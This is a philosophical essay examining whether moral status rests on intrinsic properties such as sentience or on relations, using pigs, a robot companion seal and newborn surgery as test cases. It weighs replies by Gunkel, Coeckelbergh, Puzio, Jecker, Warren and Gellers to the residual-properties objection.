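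Winther and Myskja (2023), in *Fish as fellow creatures*, defend Diamond in a different way. They reply to McMahan's question about his dog that a dog without human reason has lost nothing, because it can lead a full life as a dog, while a severely impaired human being has suffered a misfortune even if he is perfectly happy. But McMahan had already argued that we should measure an individual's fortune by what is possible given its own nature, not by what is normal for its species. Much of the disagreement is about which of these standards is right, and the story about original sin gives McMahan's at least some support.

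Winther and Myskja also consider fish, which are cold, slimy and hard to befriend. The Norwegian industry calls live farmed salmon "biomass". Winther and Myskja argue that research on pain and social behaviour in fish can help us see them as fellow creatures, but insist that our common predicament matters, not the capacities themselves. Yet they describe that predicament partly in terms of lives that can go well or badly, and they grant that our fellowship with animals rests on some shared capacities. It is unclear whether they would still ask us to include salmon among our fellow creatures if the research had shown that salmon feel nothing.

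### Rearing a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) explicitly make the role of relations depend on capacities. They argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar cognitive abilities because the baby can take part in a "person-rearing relationship" as the one being reared, and the dog can't. Such a relationship changes what the baby's activities are and how valuable they are. A baby who bangs a spoon on the table while her father feeds her is clumsily learning to eat with other people. A dog banging a spoon would not be doing the same thing, because it can't be brought up to be a person.

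On their account, being able to take part in activities like these is valuable in the same way as the intellectual or emotional sophistication that gives adults their high status. An orphan whom nobody is rearing can therefore have that status too. This is an advantage over theories that require an actual relationship, but it also brings the view close to Metz's, since the capacity distinguishes the baby from the dog and the relationship explains why that capacity is valuable.

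Tannenbaum and Jaworska try to extend their account to people with severe cognitive impairments, some of whom will never become persons in the demanding sense. Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, reply that the account needs a theory of what it is for such a being to flourish, based either on what is normal for its species or on its own intrinsic potential. They think there is good reason to reject the account. Each option has an obvious problem. A standard based on intrinsic potential may leave out the people the extension was meant to protect. A species standard includes them, but it assesses them by what others of their kind are like, and McMahan meant his story about original sin to discredit that approach.

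### If pigs felt nothing

Suppose physiologists discovered that pigs feel nothing and that their squeals are only reflexes. Palmer would lose her reason for saying that we mustn't make the sister suffer, and presumably her reason for saying that the farmer must help her. She explicitly accepts a property threshold. Tannenbaum and Jaworska also accept one for the higher status they want to explain, though theirs is the capacity to be reared as a person rather than sentience. Noddings requires a response, which is also a threshold, even if she would not call it a property.

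Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that they need one. They ask whether, even if the noise a lobster makes in boiling water were a reflex, we would have to discount it morally. They also quote the philosopher Matthew Calarco's view that we should allow that anything might take on a face. So Doris could keep her face after the physiologists' discovery. Kittay doesn't ask what a child can do before counting her as someone's child. Diamond denies that moral thinking can start from a being's capacity to suffer, and her point about the dead shows that she doesn't think respect for human beings, at least, ends when they can no longer feel. Crary agrees with her about the dead, and would add that we can't separate the squeal from its call for a response as neatly as the physiologists suppose.

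The farmhand wrongs the sister in the shed when he kicks her, even though she has no name, no place in the house and nobody who would miss her. This is strong evidence that being able to suffer is *enough* for moral status, without any relation of the kind Doris has. But it doesn't refute these authors, because it doesn't show that being able to suffer is *necessary*. A critic would have to show that to prove that every relational theory needs a property threshold. Someone could hold that the sister matters because she can suffer and that other beings matter only because of their relations. Pigs are the wrong test of whether being able to suffer is necessary, because they can already suffer.

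## The reply that properties follow from relations

In their 2025 chapter, under the heading "The Return of the Properties", Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer the residual-properties objection. They think we first respond to others and only afterwards find in them the properties that seem to justify our response. Nearly everyone who argues about pigs like Doris assumes the reverse, that a pig can suffer before anyone takes an interest in her. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are right, citing properties doesn't count against relationalism, because the properties arise from the relation.

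Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to Sætra, Nyholm and Abootaleb Safdari. Safdari proposes a relational theory called enactive relationalism and finds Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks slipping back into the approach it was supposed to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that all three critics make the same mistake of supposing that relationalists want or need to do without properties, when relationalists only want to give properties a different function.

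Suppose the resident's nephew asks why she won't leave her seal alone in the dark, and she says that it gets lonely. On the properties approach, she ought to keep the seal company only if it really does get lonely. On Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's account, she was already keeping it company and came up with its loneliness to make sense of this. They explain the change by reference to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The properties approach goes from "is" to "ought", and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reverse the order by starting from a prior "ought" and arriving at an "is".

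This account is convincing for the seal, perhaps only because hardly anyone believes that the seal is lonely. It is much less convincing for the widower across the corridor. If a nurse sits with him and says that he is lonely, we don't usually think she invented his loneliness to explain her kindness. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh offer a general theory of moral status, so it has to work for both.

### Features as they appear to us

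Coeckelbergh proposed this idea in 2010, before the objection was raised. He suggested that we keep using an entity's features as criteria for moral consideration, but only as *apparent* features, meaning features as we experience them within a particular relation and society. In a passage that Sætra quotes, he says this would replace the requirement that we know an entity's real features with certainty. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite the proposal, along with Joshua Gellers's reading of it, to show that relationalism has always allowed for properties.

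Without giving up relationalism, the resident can say that she fusses over the seal and not her hot-water bottle because the seal turns its head when she speaks, as long as she means how the turning looks to her. Apparent features, like Sætra's perceived properties, aren't intrinsic, so the proposal doesn't secretly rely on intrinsic properties. But it still allows the castaway's volleyball to have moral status.

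The 2025 reply goes further. If apparent features are criteria for moral consideration, they come before it, so the resident treats the seal considerately because it seems attentive. In the later chapter, the morally significant properties are "the outcome and not the starting point", so the seal comes to seem attentive because she treats it considerately. One could combine the two claims by saying that fondness and apparent attentiveness reinforce each other. The seal seems a little attentive, the resident grows fonder of it, and it then seems more attentive still. Many attachments probably develop this way. But if so, neither comes first, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim that relations do.

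### Kant and Žižek

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh draw on two philosophers to support the stronger claim. The first is Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to beings with minds like ours, never as they are in themselves. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that what an entity is in itself is "forever inaccessible", and that whatever we take it to be is something we have projected onto it after the fact.

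However, Kant's claim covers everything we experience, and he still distinguished between how things seem and how they are in the ordinary sense. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that during a sunny shower we can rightly call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the real thing, even though both are appearances in his special sense. Similarly, a pig's pain could be real in the ordinary sense while the seal's loneliness is a mere appearance. Defenders of the properties approach need only this ordinary distinction, which is compatible with Kant's claim.

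Kant's view also doesn't imply that we *project* what we find. Someone who could never take off her glasses wouldn't know how the room looked without them, but she would have no reason to think she was imagining the furniture. If things in themselves are inaccessible, we can't check whether our descriptions match them, so we can't discover a mismatch either.

Besides, Coeckelbergh has elsewhere rejected the contrast that this argument needs. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, he criticizes the properties approach for separating the robot as a thing in itself from the robot as it appears. He recommends a theory of knowledge without that separation, on which an entity can appear in several ways and none has automatic priority. This seems a stronger position for a relationalist, and it fits better with Coeckelbergh's interest in everyday life with robots. But anyone who holds it can't also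 argue that the real robot is hidden from us and that we fill the gap with projections.

The second philosopher is Slavoj Žižek, from whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take the idea that we posit some things retroactively, as if they had been there from the start. In *The Symptom of Ethics*, Gunkel (2022) quotes a related remark of Žižek's about symptoms in the psychoanalytic sense, whose meaning we construct retroactively rather than find in the past. Similarly, a couple who meet on a delayed train might find the delay merely annoying at the time. Ten years later, they see it as the beginning of their story and talk as though the train had been late in order to bring them together.

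Some of the history in Gunkel's essay also supports the idea. Descartes classed animals with machines, as mindless mechanisms like clocks. Kant based morality on reason and so left animals out. Gunkel thinks that moral philosophy has always needed to exclude something to mark the limits of the moral community, and that the machine has played this part. People who already harnessed, whipped and ate animals may well have welcomed the claim that animals were mindless machines.

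But the couple gave the delay a meaning without making the train late. Likewise, we may decide long after meeting pigs that their pain is a reason to treat them better, but the pain must already exist for us to pick it out. And if Descartes's readers denied that animals had minds because this suited them, the natural complaint is that they denied something true.

### Psychology, knowledge and justification

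Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reply could be about how people think, what they can know, or what justifies their treatment of others, and the chapter switches between these with little signposting.

The reply is often plausible as psychology. Coeckelbergh describes how someone in a room with a humanoid robot may feel a presence, or feel that the robot is watching, and then correct the impression by calling it "the machine". We would need experiments to find out how often such a response comes before any judgment about the robot's properties, but suppose it always does. A juror might similarly take a dislike to the defendant and only then start to find the prosecution's witnesses persuasive. If we learned this, we would trust the juror's view of the evidence less. A relationalist can fairly say that we should be just as wary of philosophers' lists of morally important properties, which tend to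 feature things philosophers are good at. However, the juror's dislike has no bearing on whether the defendant robbed the bank. It gives us a reason to look at the evidence again, and we have the same kind of reason to re-examine the lists.

As a claim about knowledge, the reply applies to relations too. If nobody can know what the seal is really like, it is unclear how anybody can know what its relations are really like. Coeckelbergh himself asked how we could be sure about an entity's relations and their moral qualities. The later chapter nevertheless calls social relationships "objectively observable". Some are, since the care home's records show that the resident has had her seal for five years. But if we can know that despite Kant's limits on knowledge, a vet can also know about a pig's nerves. The records don't show whether the resident's relationship with the seal is companionship,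 which is about as hard to establish as whether a lobster feels pain.

Coeckelbergh again answers by appealing to the unspoken knowledge that comes from living with others. He borrows an example from Donna Haraway's comments on Jacques Derrida, who had written about standing naked in front of his cat. Haraway was willing to believe that Derrida knew how to greet the cat every morning, and thought it a pity that he left this knowledge out of his philosophy. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers who write about robots should take the same kind of knowledge seriously and talk to the people who design robots and live with them.

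This is good advice, and Derrida surely knew something that he couldn't have learned from a book on feline anatomy. But he presumably knew that his cat liked one sort of greeting and disliked another, which is a fact about the cat. Living with an animal looks like a good way to learn about its properties, rather than an alternative to learning about them. People can also be wrong about their own relations, as when a man believes his marriage is happy until his wife leaves.

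Relationalists need the claim about justification most, because the residual-properties objection is about what grounds moral status. They rely on Levinas, who, as Gunkel explains, holds that obligation comes first and settles who counts as a moral subject. Some duties do come before knowledge. For example, a court has to presume that a defendant is innocent before it knows whether he is, and it had this duty even if he turns out to be guilty. Perhaps we owe a similar presumption to everyone and everything we meet.

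The court has a duty to presume innocence, though, because some defendants *are* innocent and it would be terrible to punish them. If no defendant could ever be innocent, the presumption would be pointless. Similarly, a duty to respond before we know what we are dealing with makes sense if some of the beings we meet can suffer. A follower of Levinas would reject this explanation because it again bases ethics on facts about beings, and could insist that the obligation is basic. That isn't unreasonable in itself, since Singer also has to treat something as basic, namely that suffering matters. But Singer can use that claim to explain why a cry from a ditch calls for help and a creaking gate doesn't, which a follower of Levinas still has to explain.

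### Fur, motors and loneliness

The same difficulty arises in the resident's case. If an entity's properties were only products of our response to it, they couldn't explain why the resident responds to the seal and not the toaster.

Relationalists can reply by limiting the claim. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh apply the reversal to morally significant properties, the ones philosophers have used as criteria, and nobody has proposed fur as a criterion. So the fur, motors and squeaks come first, the resident responds to them, and she then finds loneliness and affection in the seal. Coeckelbergh notes that other people in a nursing home may also encourage or condemn a resident's relation with a robot. They are unlikely to encourage one with a toaster. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) also stresses verbal and non-verbal "languages of suffering". The resident learned long ago from babies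 and kittens what a squeak can mean, but she has learned no such meaning for a toaster's click.

This explains the difference well, but it also means accepting Sætra's point that the seal's features help to determine how people relate to it. Relationalists can accept that, because causing a relation is different from grounding moral status. But that distinction already answers the objection, so the claim that properties follow from relations adds little.

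The limited claim also fails for the kitten. When somebody steps on its tail, it squeaks because it is in pain, and people sympathize afterwards. The pain comes before anyone's response, whereas people respond to the seal before they find any feeling in it. Pain is also as morally significant as any property on the philosophers' lists.

A bolder relationalist could refuse to explain why the toaster is different. Gunkel discusses Calarco's willingness to consider that dirt, hair and fingernails might have a claim on us, and objects only that the list leaves out machines. On this view, the toaster might also take on a face but hasn't yet. That is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people keep getting attached to robot seals and so rarely to toasters. Paro's engineers presumably gave the robot seal fur because they expected it to encourage attachment.

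### Pain that nobody notices

Well into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. Many doctors thought newborns felt little or no pain. Some babies received a drug that paralysed them, so they couldn't struggle or cry.

These doctors made a dreadful mistake, and a theory of moral status should let us say what it was. That is difficult if we find pain in others only because we have already responded to them, since the doctors didn't respond to the babies as beings in pain and so found no pain.

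Relationalists can reply that the doctors trusted a theory about the infant nervous system more than they trusted a baby's scream. A mother holding that baby wouldn't have needed a theory to believe it was in pain. Coeckelbergh concludes that we need "less certainty and more caution and patience" in thinking about moral standing, and a surgeon who took this advice would have used the anaesthetic. In this case, attention to how the babies appeared would have led to better treatment than the properties approach did as those doctors applied it. Critics of relationalism usually give this point too little weight.

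But the surgeon needed to be cautious because the babies might be in pain, whatever anyone thought. This is clearest with the paralysed babies, who gave no sign of suffering, verbal or not, for anyone in the operating theatre to respond to. A relationalist could correctly say that we know from other babies how these ones would have cried, but that matters only because the drug stopped the crying without stopping the pain.

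Coeckelbergh leaves room for mistakes by allowing that some ways of seeing an entity may be better than others. One could add that a way of seeing is better if it holds up under longer and closer acquaintance. The old way of seeing newborns didn't hold up when researchers in the 1980s measured stress hormones during surgery and found much stronger reactions in newborns who had received less anaesthetic. This standard would also suit the pragmatism that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mention, on which moral status is a problem we have to resolve in a social situation rather than a fact in some eternal realm of value. The truth about a baby's pain would then be whatever people would come to accept if they looked long and carefully enough.

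On this version, a whole hospital or a whole society can be wrong in both of the ways that worry Torrance. This view of truth is defensible, but it no longer makes the baby's pain follow from anyone's actual response. The careful looking also includes the kind of blood tests that a defender of the properties approach would have ordered.

We also don't have to choose between physical tests and sympathy when judging whether others have experiences. Torrance asks us to imagine two people who are alike in every relevant bodily and behavioural respect, but only one of whom has experiences. He thinks this would be so bizarre that experience must depend on natural features which others can in principle investigate. He also cites the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who argues that we often see that someone is sad without inferring it from their expression. Gallagher connects this ability with the way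 infants interact with their carers, so his account should appeal to relationalists. But on that account, the sadness we see is the other person's own and isn't created by our seeing it.

### Turning the charge round

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh finish by reversing Sætra's accusation. They say that the properties approach is, and always has been, "a camouflaged variety of relationalism", because its defenders mistake an effect of our dealings with others for their cause. Their reasoning seems to be this:

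1. On the properties approach, an entity's moral status depends on its properties.
2. An entity's properties depend on how we relate to it.
3. So, on the properties approach, an entity's moral status depends on how we relate to it.

The argument has the same weakness as Sætra's. The second premise is plausible if it is about the properties we *ascribe* to an entity, but the first is about the properties it *has*. The doctors' relation to newborns affected whether the doctors ascribed pain to them, but on the properties approach, the newborns' moral status never depended on whether doctors did so.

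Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that nobody has ever applied a property that people didn't first ascribe, so in practice the properties approach depends on ascriptions. Sætra lends this some support when he says that defenders of the approach could describe rationality, sentience and consciousness as social constructs that change over time, with consequences for who counts. But a concept can change while the thing it applies to stays the same. Pluto itself didn't change when astronomers decided in 2006 that it wasn't a planet. Similarly, if biologists revise their definition of sentience, some animals may start or stop counting as sentient, but the revision won't change what a crab feels in boiling water.

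The countercharge is more effective against the *choice* of property, which biology can't settle. People have sometimes chosen a property to suit themselves, as when they settled on reason and then judged that those they wanted to exploit lacked it. So defenders of the properties approach need an argument for their chosen property that doesn't merely reflect which beings they already favour. Many of them accept this. Singer, for example, argues from sentience that people should extend concern to animals they eat, such as pigs, so his choice of property can hardly just reflect how people already relate to those animals.

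At one point Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim only that their description is "just as likely" as Sætra's. That would be enough to leave neither side with an advantage, since each could redescribe the other's theory in its own terms. But if both descriptions were correct, relationalism and the properties approach would be the same theory, which the example of the two seals rules out.

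## The reply that properties are themselves relational

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh let properties back into their theory, provided the relation comes first. Other relationalists want to go further. They agree with the critics that earlier versions of relationalism stayed too close to the properties approach, but they respond by treating properties themselves as relational. If a pig's ability to feel pain is a matter of relations, a theory that relies on it doesn't rely on anything intrinsic.

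### Safdari and the enactive mind

Abootaleb Safdari, a philosopher at the University of Bremen, called Coeckelbergh's version of relationalism superficial and proposed enactive relationalism in a 2025 article. Sætra doubts relationalism because properties reappear in it, whereas Safdari responds to the same problem with another relational theory.

Enactivism is the theory that a mind is something a living being *does* as it deals with its surroundings. It opposes an older view that the mind forms representations of the world and operates on them, much as a computer processes data. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, restates the idea he developed with Francisco Varela and Eleanor Rosch that a living being brings forth a world. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar would be the same molecule if nothing were alive, but it is *food* only because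 something needs it.

Other people can be part of this activity. Two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor sometimes both step to the same side, then both to the other, and so on. Neither wants to keep doing this, and we couldn't explain it by studying either of them alone.

An enactive relationalist could use this against Sætra, who starts with a resident and a seal that already have all their features and relate to each other because of them. If minds form through interaction, some of the features he cites don't exist before the relation.

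But enactivists tend to be strict about what can take part in a social interaction. One influential definition requires at least two autonomous agents whose autonomy the interaction doesn't destroy. Something is autonomous if its own processes keep it going in conditions where it could easily break down. A pig is autonomous because it has to keep eating and breathing to stay alive. Paro isn't, because a nurse could leave it in a cupboard all winter, charge it in the spring, and it would work as well as before. On this definition, the resident has never interacted socially with her seal because of what the seal is like.

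In *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation*, Safdari (2023) is more generous to robots, arguing that people can have "basic trust" in a robot, which they experience within the relation instead of calculating from evidence. This trust grows out of basic empathy and a long and complicated enough history of interaction. That would distinguish the companion seal from the one in its box. However, the trust is the resident's, and it doesn't show that anyone could wrong the seal.

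Enactive ideas can also count against robot rights. *Robot Rights?* (2020) notes that a park bench is a different thing to a skateboarder or a homeless person than to a casual visitor. It likewise treats robots as artefacts that human practices make what they are, and proposes in its subtitle that we talk about human welfare instead of robot rights. It says that Coeckelbergh's approach resembles its own only on the surface. Whether something is a bench depends entirely on how people use it, yet nobody thinks they owe a bench anything.

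Enactivists also disagree about how much of a living being is relational. McGann, in *Facing life*, finds a tension in how they describe bodies. Sometimes they describe a body as a unity with its own identity, which forms "an intrinsic basis for value". At other times they say that body and environment define each other, so that we can't really separate them. *What is the Enactive Account of the Human Self?* (2026) discusses a similar problem about selves, which seem to depend on other people but also on having a distinct body. Someone who turns to enactivism to avoid intrinsic properties has to take a side in this dispute, because if the living body is an intrinsic basis for value, enactivism brings those properties back.

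### Puzio's eco-relational view

In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Anna Puzio (2024) calls her view "eco-relational". "Eco" refers to the entire house in which we live, including animals and robots. She objects that robot ethics starts with separate entities and only then considers their relationships. In her view, we are already entangled with non-human things in how we exist, perceive and act. She describes Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach as "modest" by comparison.

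In *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach*, Puzio (2024) thinks philosophers understand consciousness, sentience and intelligence in an abstract, idealized way, and she wants to reconnect these concepts to bodies, contexts and actions. She cites research by Fuchs, according to which perception, conscious experience and emotion always rely on the brain, the body and the environment working together. She adds that no one is a "pure human", because we need bacteria, insects, plants and much else to live, and that our actions also involve nonhumans. In robotic surgery, for example, the machine improves the surgeon's precision and view of the patient, and Puzio regards the operation as a joint action for which the surgeon and the machine share responsibility.

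Nancy Jecker, who with Atuire and Ajei defended Klara's claim to be a person, wrote a commentary that calls this view "extremely relational". She takes the argument to be roughly this:

1. The best alternatives to relationalism base personhood on consciousness, sentience or intelligence.
2. These exist only in bodies, contexts and actions.
3. So they are relational.
4. So the alternatives to relationalism are relational too.

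Puzio replies that her article wasn't about personhood, and she seems more interested in changing how we think about agency and responsibility. But if the argument works, it defeats the residual-properties objection, because any property Sætra traced the resident's affection back to would itself be relational.

### The sense of being a subject

Jecker suggests that even if consciousness, sentience and intelligence are relational, some other basis for personhood may not be. Her candidate is *pre-reflective self-consciousness*, the bare sense of being the subject of one's own experience. A man who wakes up with toothache feels the pain as his own without having to work out whose it is. Jecker follows the philosopher Dan Zahavi, who holds that we can't reduce this sense to relations, even when people share a feeling. When a football crowd celebrates a goal, the fans may experience it together,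 but there is still something it is like for each of them.

Puzio answers that other researchers have strongly opposed this concept. She finds it "highly speculative" to assume a consciousness that "emerges independently from others", because human beings have lived in relation to other people and the world from the beginning.

She may well be right about how consciousness emerges. A baby can't survive unless somebody feeds it, and perhaps it would never develop much of a mind without company. But Jecker doesn't need to deny this, because her claim is about what it is to be the subject of an experience, not how anyone came to be one. The man with toothache may have needed his parents in order to become conscious at all, but his tooth would hurt just as much if they had died years ago.

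A relationalist could say that "for me" already expresses a relation between an experience and the person who has it. Perhaps it does, but that relation doesn't involve anyone or anything else, and the man can stand in it when he is alone in the house.

Jecker's example is more damaging to the argument than she suggests. She introduces pre-reflective self-consciousness as a property that might not be relational even if consciousness were. But she quotes a definition on which it is implicit in *all* consciousness. If so, and if Zahavi is right that we can't reduce it to relations, we can't fully reduce consciousness to relations either. The same is presumably true of a pig's pain, since a pig in pain doesn't have to work out whose pain it is.

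### What pain needs and what pain is

Even someone who rejects Jecker's example has reason to doubt that sentience is relational *because* it exists only in bodies, contexts and actions.

Having a body isn't a relation to something else, at least not in the way that having an owner is, because a pig's body is part of the pig, or simply is the pig. If sentience needs a body, then people who think sentience belongs to a mind that could exist without one are wrong. But Singer never thought that pigs had such minds, and he can agree that their sentience is entirely physical.

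Contexts are more promising, since they include other beings. But a thing can need others to acquire a feature that isn't itself a relation to them. A loaf has a crust because somebody baked it. The crust is still a feature of the loaf, and a perfect duplicate would have the same crust even if nobody had baked it. Similarly, a pig needed a mother, milk and air to develop the capacity to feel pain, and it will lose that capacity without air. In Dancy's terms, these could all be enabling conditions.

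Some conditions do consist partly in a relation to something else. Skin is sunburnt only if the sun burned it, so a duplicate patch of skin burned by a lamp would not be sunburnt. Donald Davidson, who used this example in discussing thoughts, pointed out that sunburn is nevertheless a condition of the skin. The two patches would hurt equally, and a doctor would have no reason to offer less pain relief for the lamp burn. So even if the correct description of a condition mentions something outside the body, what matters morally about the condition may not depend on that thing.

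Puzio's claim is more plausible for some of the other capacities she discusses. A resident's knowledge of the way to the kitchen depends on where the kitchen is, and an exact duplicate of her in a different building would get lost. Intelligence may often depend on surroundings in this way, and so may agency, since a surgeon can't perform robotic surgery without the robot. But it doesn't follow that pain does too, and most defenders of the properties approach who write about animals care more about pain than about that kind of knowledge.

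The appeal to action also has trouble with the newborns whom doctors paralysed for surgery, since it is hard to say what action their pain consisted of. An enactivist might fairly answer that their bodies were still doing a lot, such as pumping blood and releasing stress hormones, since enactivists don't limit activity to visible movement. But these processes happened inside the babies, not between them and the doctors.

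### If every property is relational

Suppose these doubts are mistaken, and a pig's capacity to feel pain does consist in relations between its brain, body and surroundings. Doris and her sister in the fattening shed both stand in such relations, so both can feel pain. If that capacity is what matters, the farmhand wrongs the sister by kicking her, just as he would wrong Doris.

That answer is right, but it is also Singer's. He could accept everything Puzio says about sentience and still use Coeckelbergh's three-line argument, with sentience as *p*. He would have learned something about what sentience is, but not that a pig matters because of her name or her place by the stove, the kinds of relation that distinguished Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's theory from his.

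If every property is relational, nobody can accuse relationalists of secretly relying on intrinsic ones, because there aren't any. But then relationalists can't set themselves apart by saying that moral status depends on relations and not on intrinsic properties, because this would be true of every theory. As we saw, Sætra's objection becomes trivial if "properties" includes being somebody's companion, and the reply to it becomes trivial in the same way if "relations" includes being able to feel pain.

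People would still disagree about whether the companion seal has moral status. Some would say that only the relations that make up sentience give moral status, and others that five years of companionship can too. This is the old dispute between the properties approach and relationalism in a new vocabulary, which doesn't help to settle it.

Puzio sees part of this problem. She grants that we can, in a certain sense, interpret anything as a relationship, and says we need to find out which relationships have moral value. She also says she does not want to erase all differences between entities, and stresses that each has its "own way of being". This is sensible, but the critics can ask their question again. It is hard to describe a pig's way of being without mentioning that it feels things, or to explain why the seal's is different without mentioning that, as far as anyone can tell, the seal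 doesn't.

### Courts, rivers and batteries

Jecker also worries about the practical consequences. If a robot and a surgeon act jointly and the patient dies, somebody still has to decide who is responsible, and ethics and law generally assign responsibility to individuals. She suggests accepting that persons may, strictly speaking, consist partly of their relations to other things, while we keep using a simpler picture in court and in ordinary moral thinking.

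Puzio rejects the gap and cites legal scholars who are rethinking the division between persons and things. Some propose a third category for animals, and Kamil Mamak argues that criminal law should protect relationships with robots. But Puzio concedes that none of these proposals fully carries out a deeper relational approach, and that many rest on characteristics such as sentience and intelligence. The proposals show that the law can accommodate animals and machines, but not that it can do so without relying on properties.

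Joshua Gellers objects that the view is "not ecological enough". He thinks Puzio should have started from an ethical system, such as Deep Ecology or care ethics, instead of from separate concepts like agency. He also wants to bring machines into the moral universe through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. This at least specifies which relations count, and importance to an environment is not intrinsic. But it probably wouldn't help the companion seal, which affects the larger environment mainly by using electricity and eventually becoming waste.

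Gellers also defends Coeckelbergh's talk of properties as they appear to "us" and suggests that "us" can include the non-human world. Puzio finds the idea interesting but vague, and doubts that we should impose our understanding of properties on animals. The idea also seems difficult to apply. A cat that sleeps on the seal may find it soft, but that is little evidence of whether the seal has moral status.

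Puzio agrees with Gellers on the main point, that robot ethics should be ecologically sound. She asks whether our relationships with non-human things could justify special protection for them, and leaves the answer to future research. That answer will have to rest on more than our entanglement with these things. We are entangled with both a river and an old battery thrown into it, but only the river seems to need protection.

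## Views that give both properties and relations a role

A relationalist who wants to protect the river and not the battery could say that rivers, unlike batteries, are full of living things. This would concede part of the residual-properties objection, because a feature of the river would then count alongside our connections with it. Several philosophers have deliberately made such concessions. They rely on properties openly, but they may have given up some of what made relationalism attractive.

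### Warren's seven principles

The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren combined the two before most of the debate about robots began. In her book *Moral Status*, Warren (1997) argues that no single property will do as the only criterion, and she proposes seven principles instead. Roughly, they are:

1. We may not kill or harm living things without good reason.
2. We may not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless an important goal leaves no other feasible way.
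3. Moral agents have full and equal basic rights.
4. Human beings who are sentient but aren't moral agents have the same rights as moral agents, as far as their capacities allow.
5. Living things that matter to their ecosystem have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties alone would give them, and so may species and habitats.
6. So do animals that belong to a mixed community with human beings.
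7. Moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, where this is feasible and morally permissible.

The first three principles rest on intrinsic properties and the other four on relations. Together they fit many common convictions. Under them, a newborn baby has the same rights as an adult, though she is no more a moral agent than a piglet. The second principle protects both Doris and her sister in the fattening shed, and the sixth gives Doris extra protection. A review in Times Higher Education found the book thorough but "somewhat hesitant", and phrases such as "good reason" and "feasible" do leave much to judgement.

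The order of the principles matters because each relational principle applies only within limits set by earlier ones. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, shows why Warren needs such a rule. Warren sometimes appeals to human benefit, for example when she says we might be wise to give plant species moral status if we want humanity to flourish. Lovering replies that a racist could then give full moral status only to white people, on the grounds that this would help white people to flourish. Warren can't answer that race is morally irrelevant as an intrinsic property, because the racist appeals to a relation.

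Lovering considers whether she could avoid the problem by giving intrinsic properties priority. People of all races are moral agents, so they all have full moral status, and no appeal to anyone's benefit can take it away. This is the protection the abolitionist in the slave society needed. But relations can then only add to a status that intrinsic properties already secure, so a relationalist who accepts this can no longer say that relations have priority.

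Under Warren's seventh principle, if the resident believes that her companion seal has moral status, the nurses should respect her belief as far as they can, though perhaps not for the seal's sake. *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* quotes Warren as holding that the obligations that come with moral status are owed *to* the entity that has it. She also defines moral status in terms of an entity's needs, interests or well-being, and the seal presumably has none. So the nurses seem to be respecting the resident, and the seal has only what Müller calls derived moral status. Lovering finds a similar conflict in Warren's appeals to human benefit, since by her own definition, benefit to us isn't enough to give anything moral status.

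### Whether we can simply add relations

Coeckelbergh discussed Warren's theory in 2010, when he first proposed his own. He doesn't object to using several criteria, but he thinks that property-based and relational criteria belong to different pictures of the social world. In the first picture, individuals and their rights or interests come first, and society exists to serve them. In the second, individuals' relations with others partly make them what they are. He complains that Warren adds relational criteria to property-based ones as if nothing else had to change. He also dislikes her calling relations "properties" of an entity, as though the entity possessed them. Even consciousness, he says, isn't something we have the way we have a house or a car.

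The two pictures conflict, but Warren may not need either of them. Tom ought to water Rosa's tomatoes because he promised, and he ought not to push her off a ladder because it would hurt her. He can accept both duties without deciding whether individuals come before society.

Coeckelbergh has a stronger case if he means that the two kinds of criteria affect each other. Delon, who thinks that moral status has both intrinsic and extrinsic sources, points out that an animal's capacities limit the relationships it can have, and that its surroundings can change what it needs and expects. After a year by the stove, Doris might be miserable in the fattening shed in a way that her sister, who has never lived anywhere else, is not. We can't work out what the family owes Doris by adding a fixed amount for friendship to what they owe any pig. This interaction complicates a combined theory but doesn't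 make it incoherent.

In the same paper, Coeckelbergh comes close to a combined view. He suggests that robots that take part in social life might have "soft rights", weaker than human rights. He then hesitates, because the words "soft" and "hard" suggest that the standard approach is better. He is right to hesitate, because someone who thinks that all moral consideration comes from relations has no obvious reason to treat rights with a relational basis as weaker.

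### Gellers on properties in a relational framework

Joshua Gellers's *Rights for Robots* (2020) takes an explicitly relational approach but still gives properties a role. Gellers finds consciousness, intelligence and autonomy hard to define or detect, and thinks arguments from dignity are circular. He also finds problems with relational grounds for moral status. Courts have granted legal personhood to ships and companies because society needed it, but they usually grant it to animals or rivers only after the damage has begun. Many Indigenous traditions treat animals and rivers as kin, but they differ on what counts as kin. Gellers concludes that no property or relation is enough by itself, and that our relations with things often depend on their properties.

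He therefore proposes a framework that rates an entity on six scales: its mental life, its autonomy, its capacity to hold rights, the usefulness of making it a legal person, its place in its surroundings, and its physical make-up. No scale has a minimum score, and the importance of each varies with the situation. One person may care most about whether a robot seems conscious, and another about whether it seems intelligent. Gellers means properties as they appear within an encounter, a phrase he takes from Coeckelbergh. He thinks an entity's qualities "structure but do not wholly determine" how we should treat it.

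One of Gellers's examples shows how little guidance this gives. In 2019 YouTube's algorithm began to remove videos of fighting robots because it classified them as breaking the rule against showing animal cruelty. Most people would call this a mistake, since the robots couldn't suffer. But on Gellers's framework, a viewer moved by the way the robots staggered and fell could weigh the considerations differently, and it is hard to say what she would have got wrong.

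Relationalists promised to free us from human chauvinism and from the troublesome focus on traits. Sætra says that anyone who concedes a role to properties, as Gellers does, has to give up some of these advantages.

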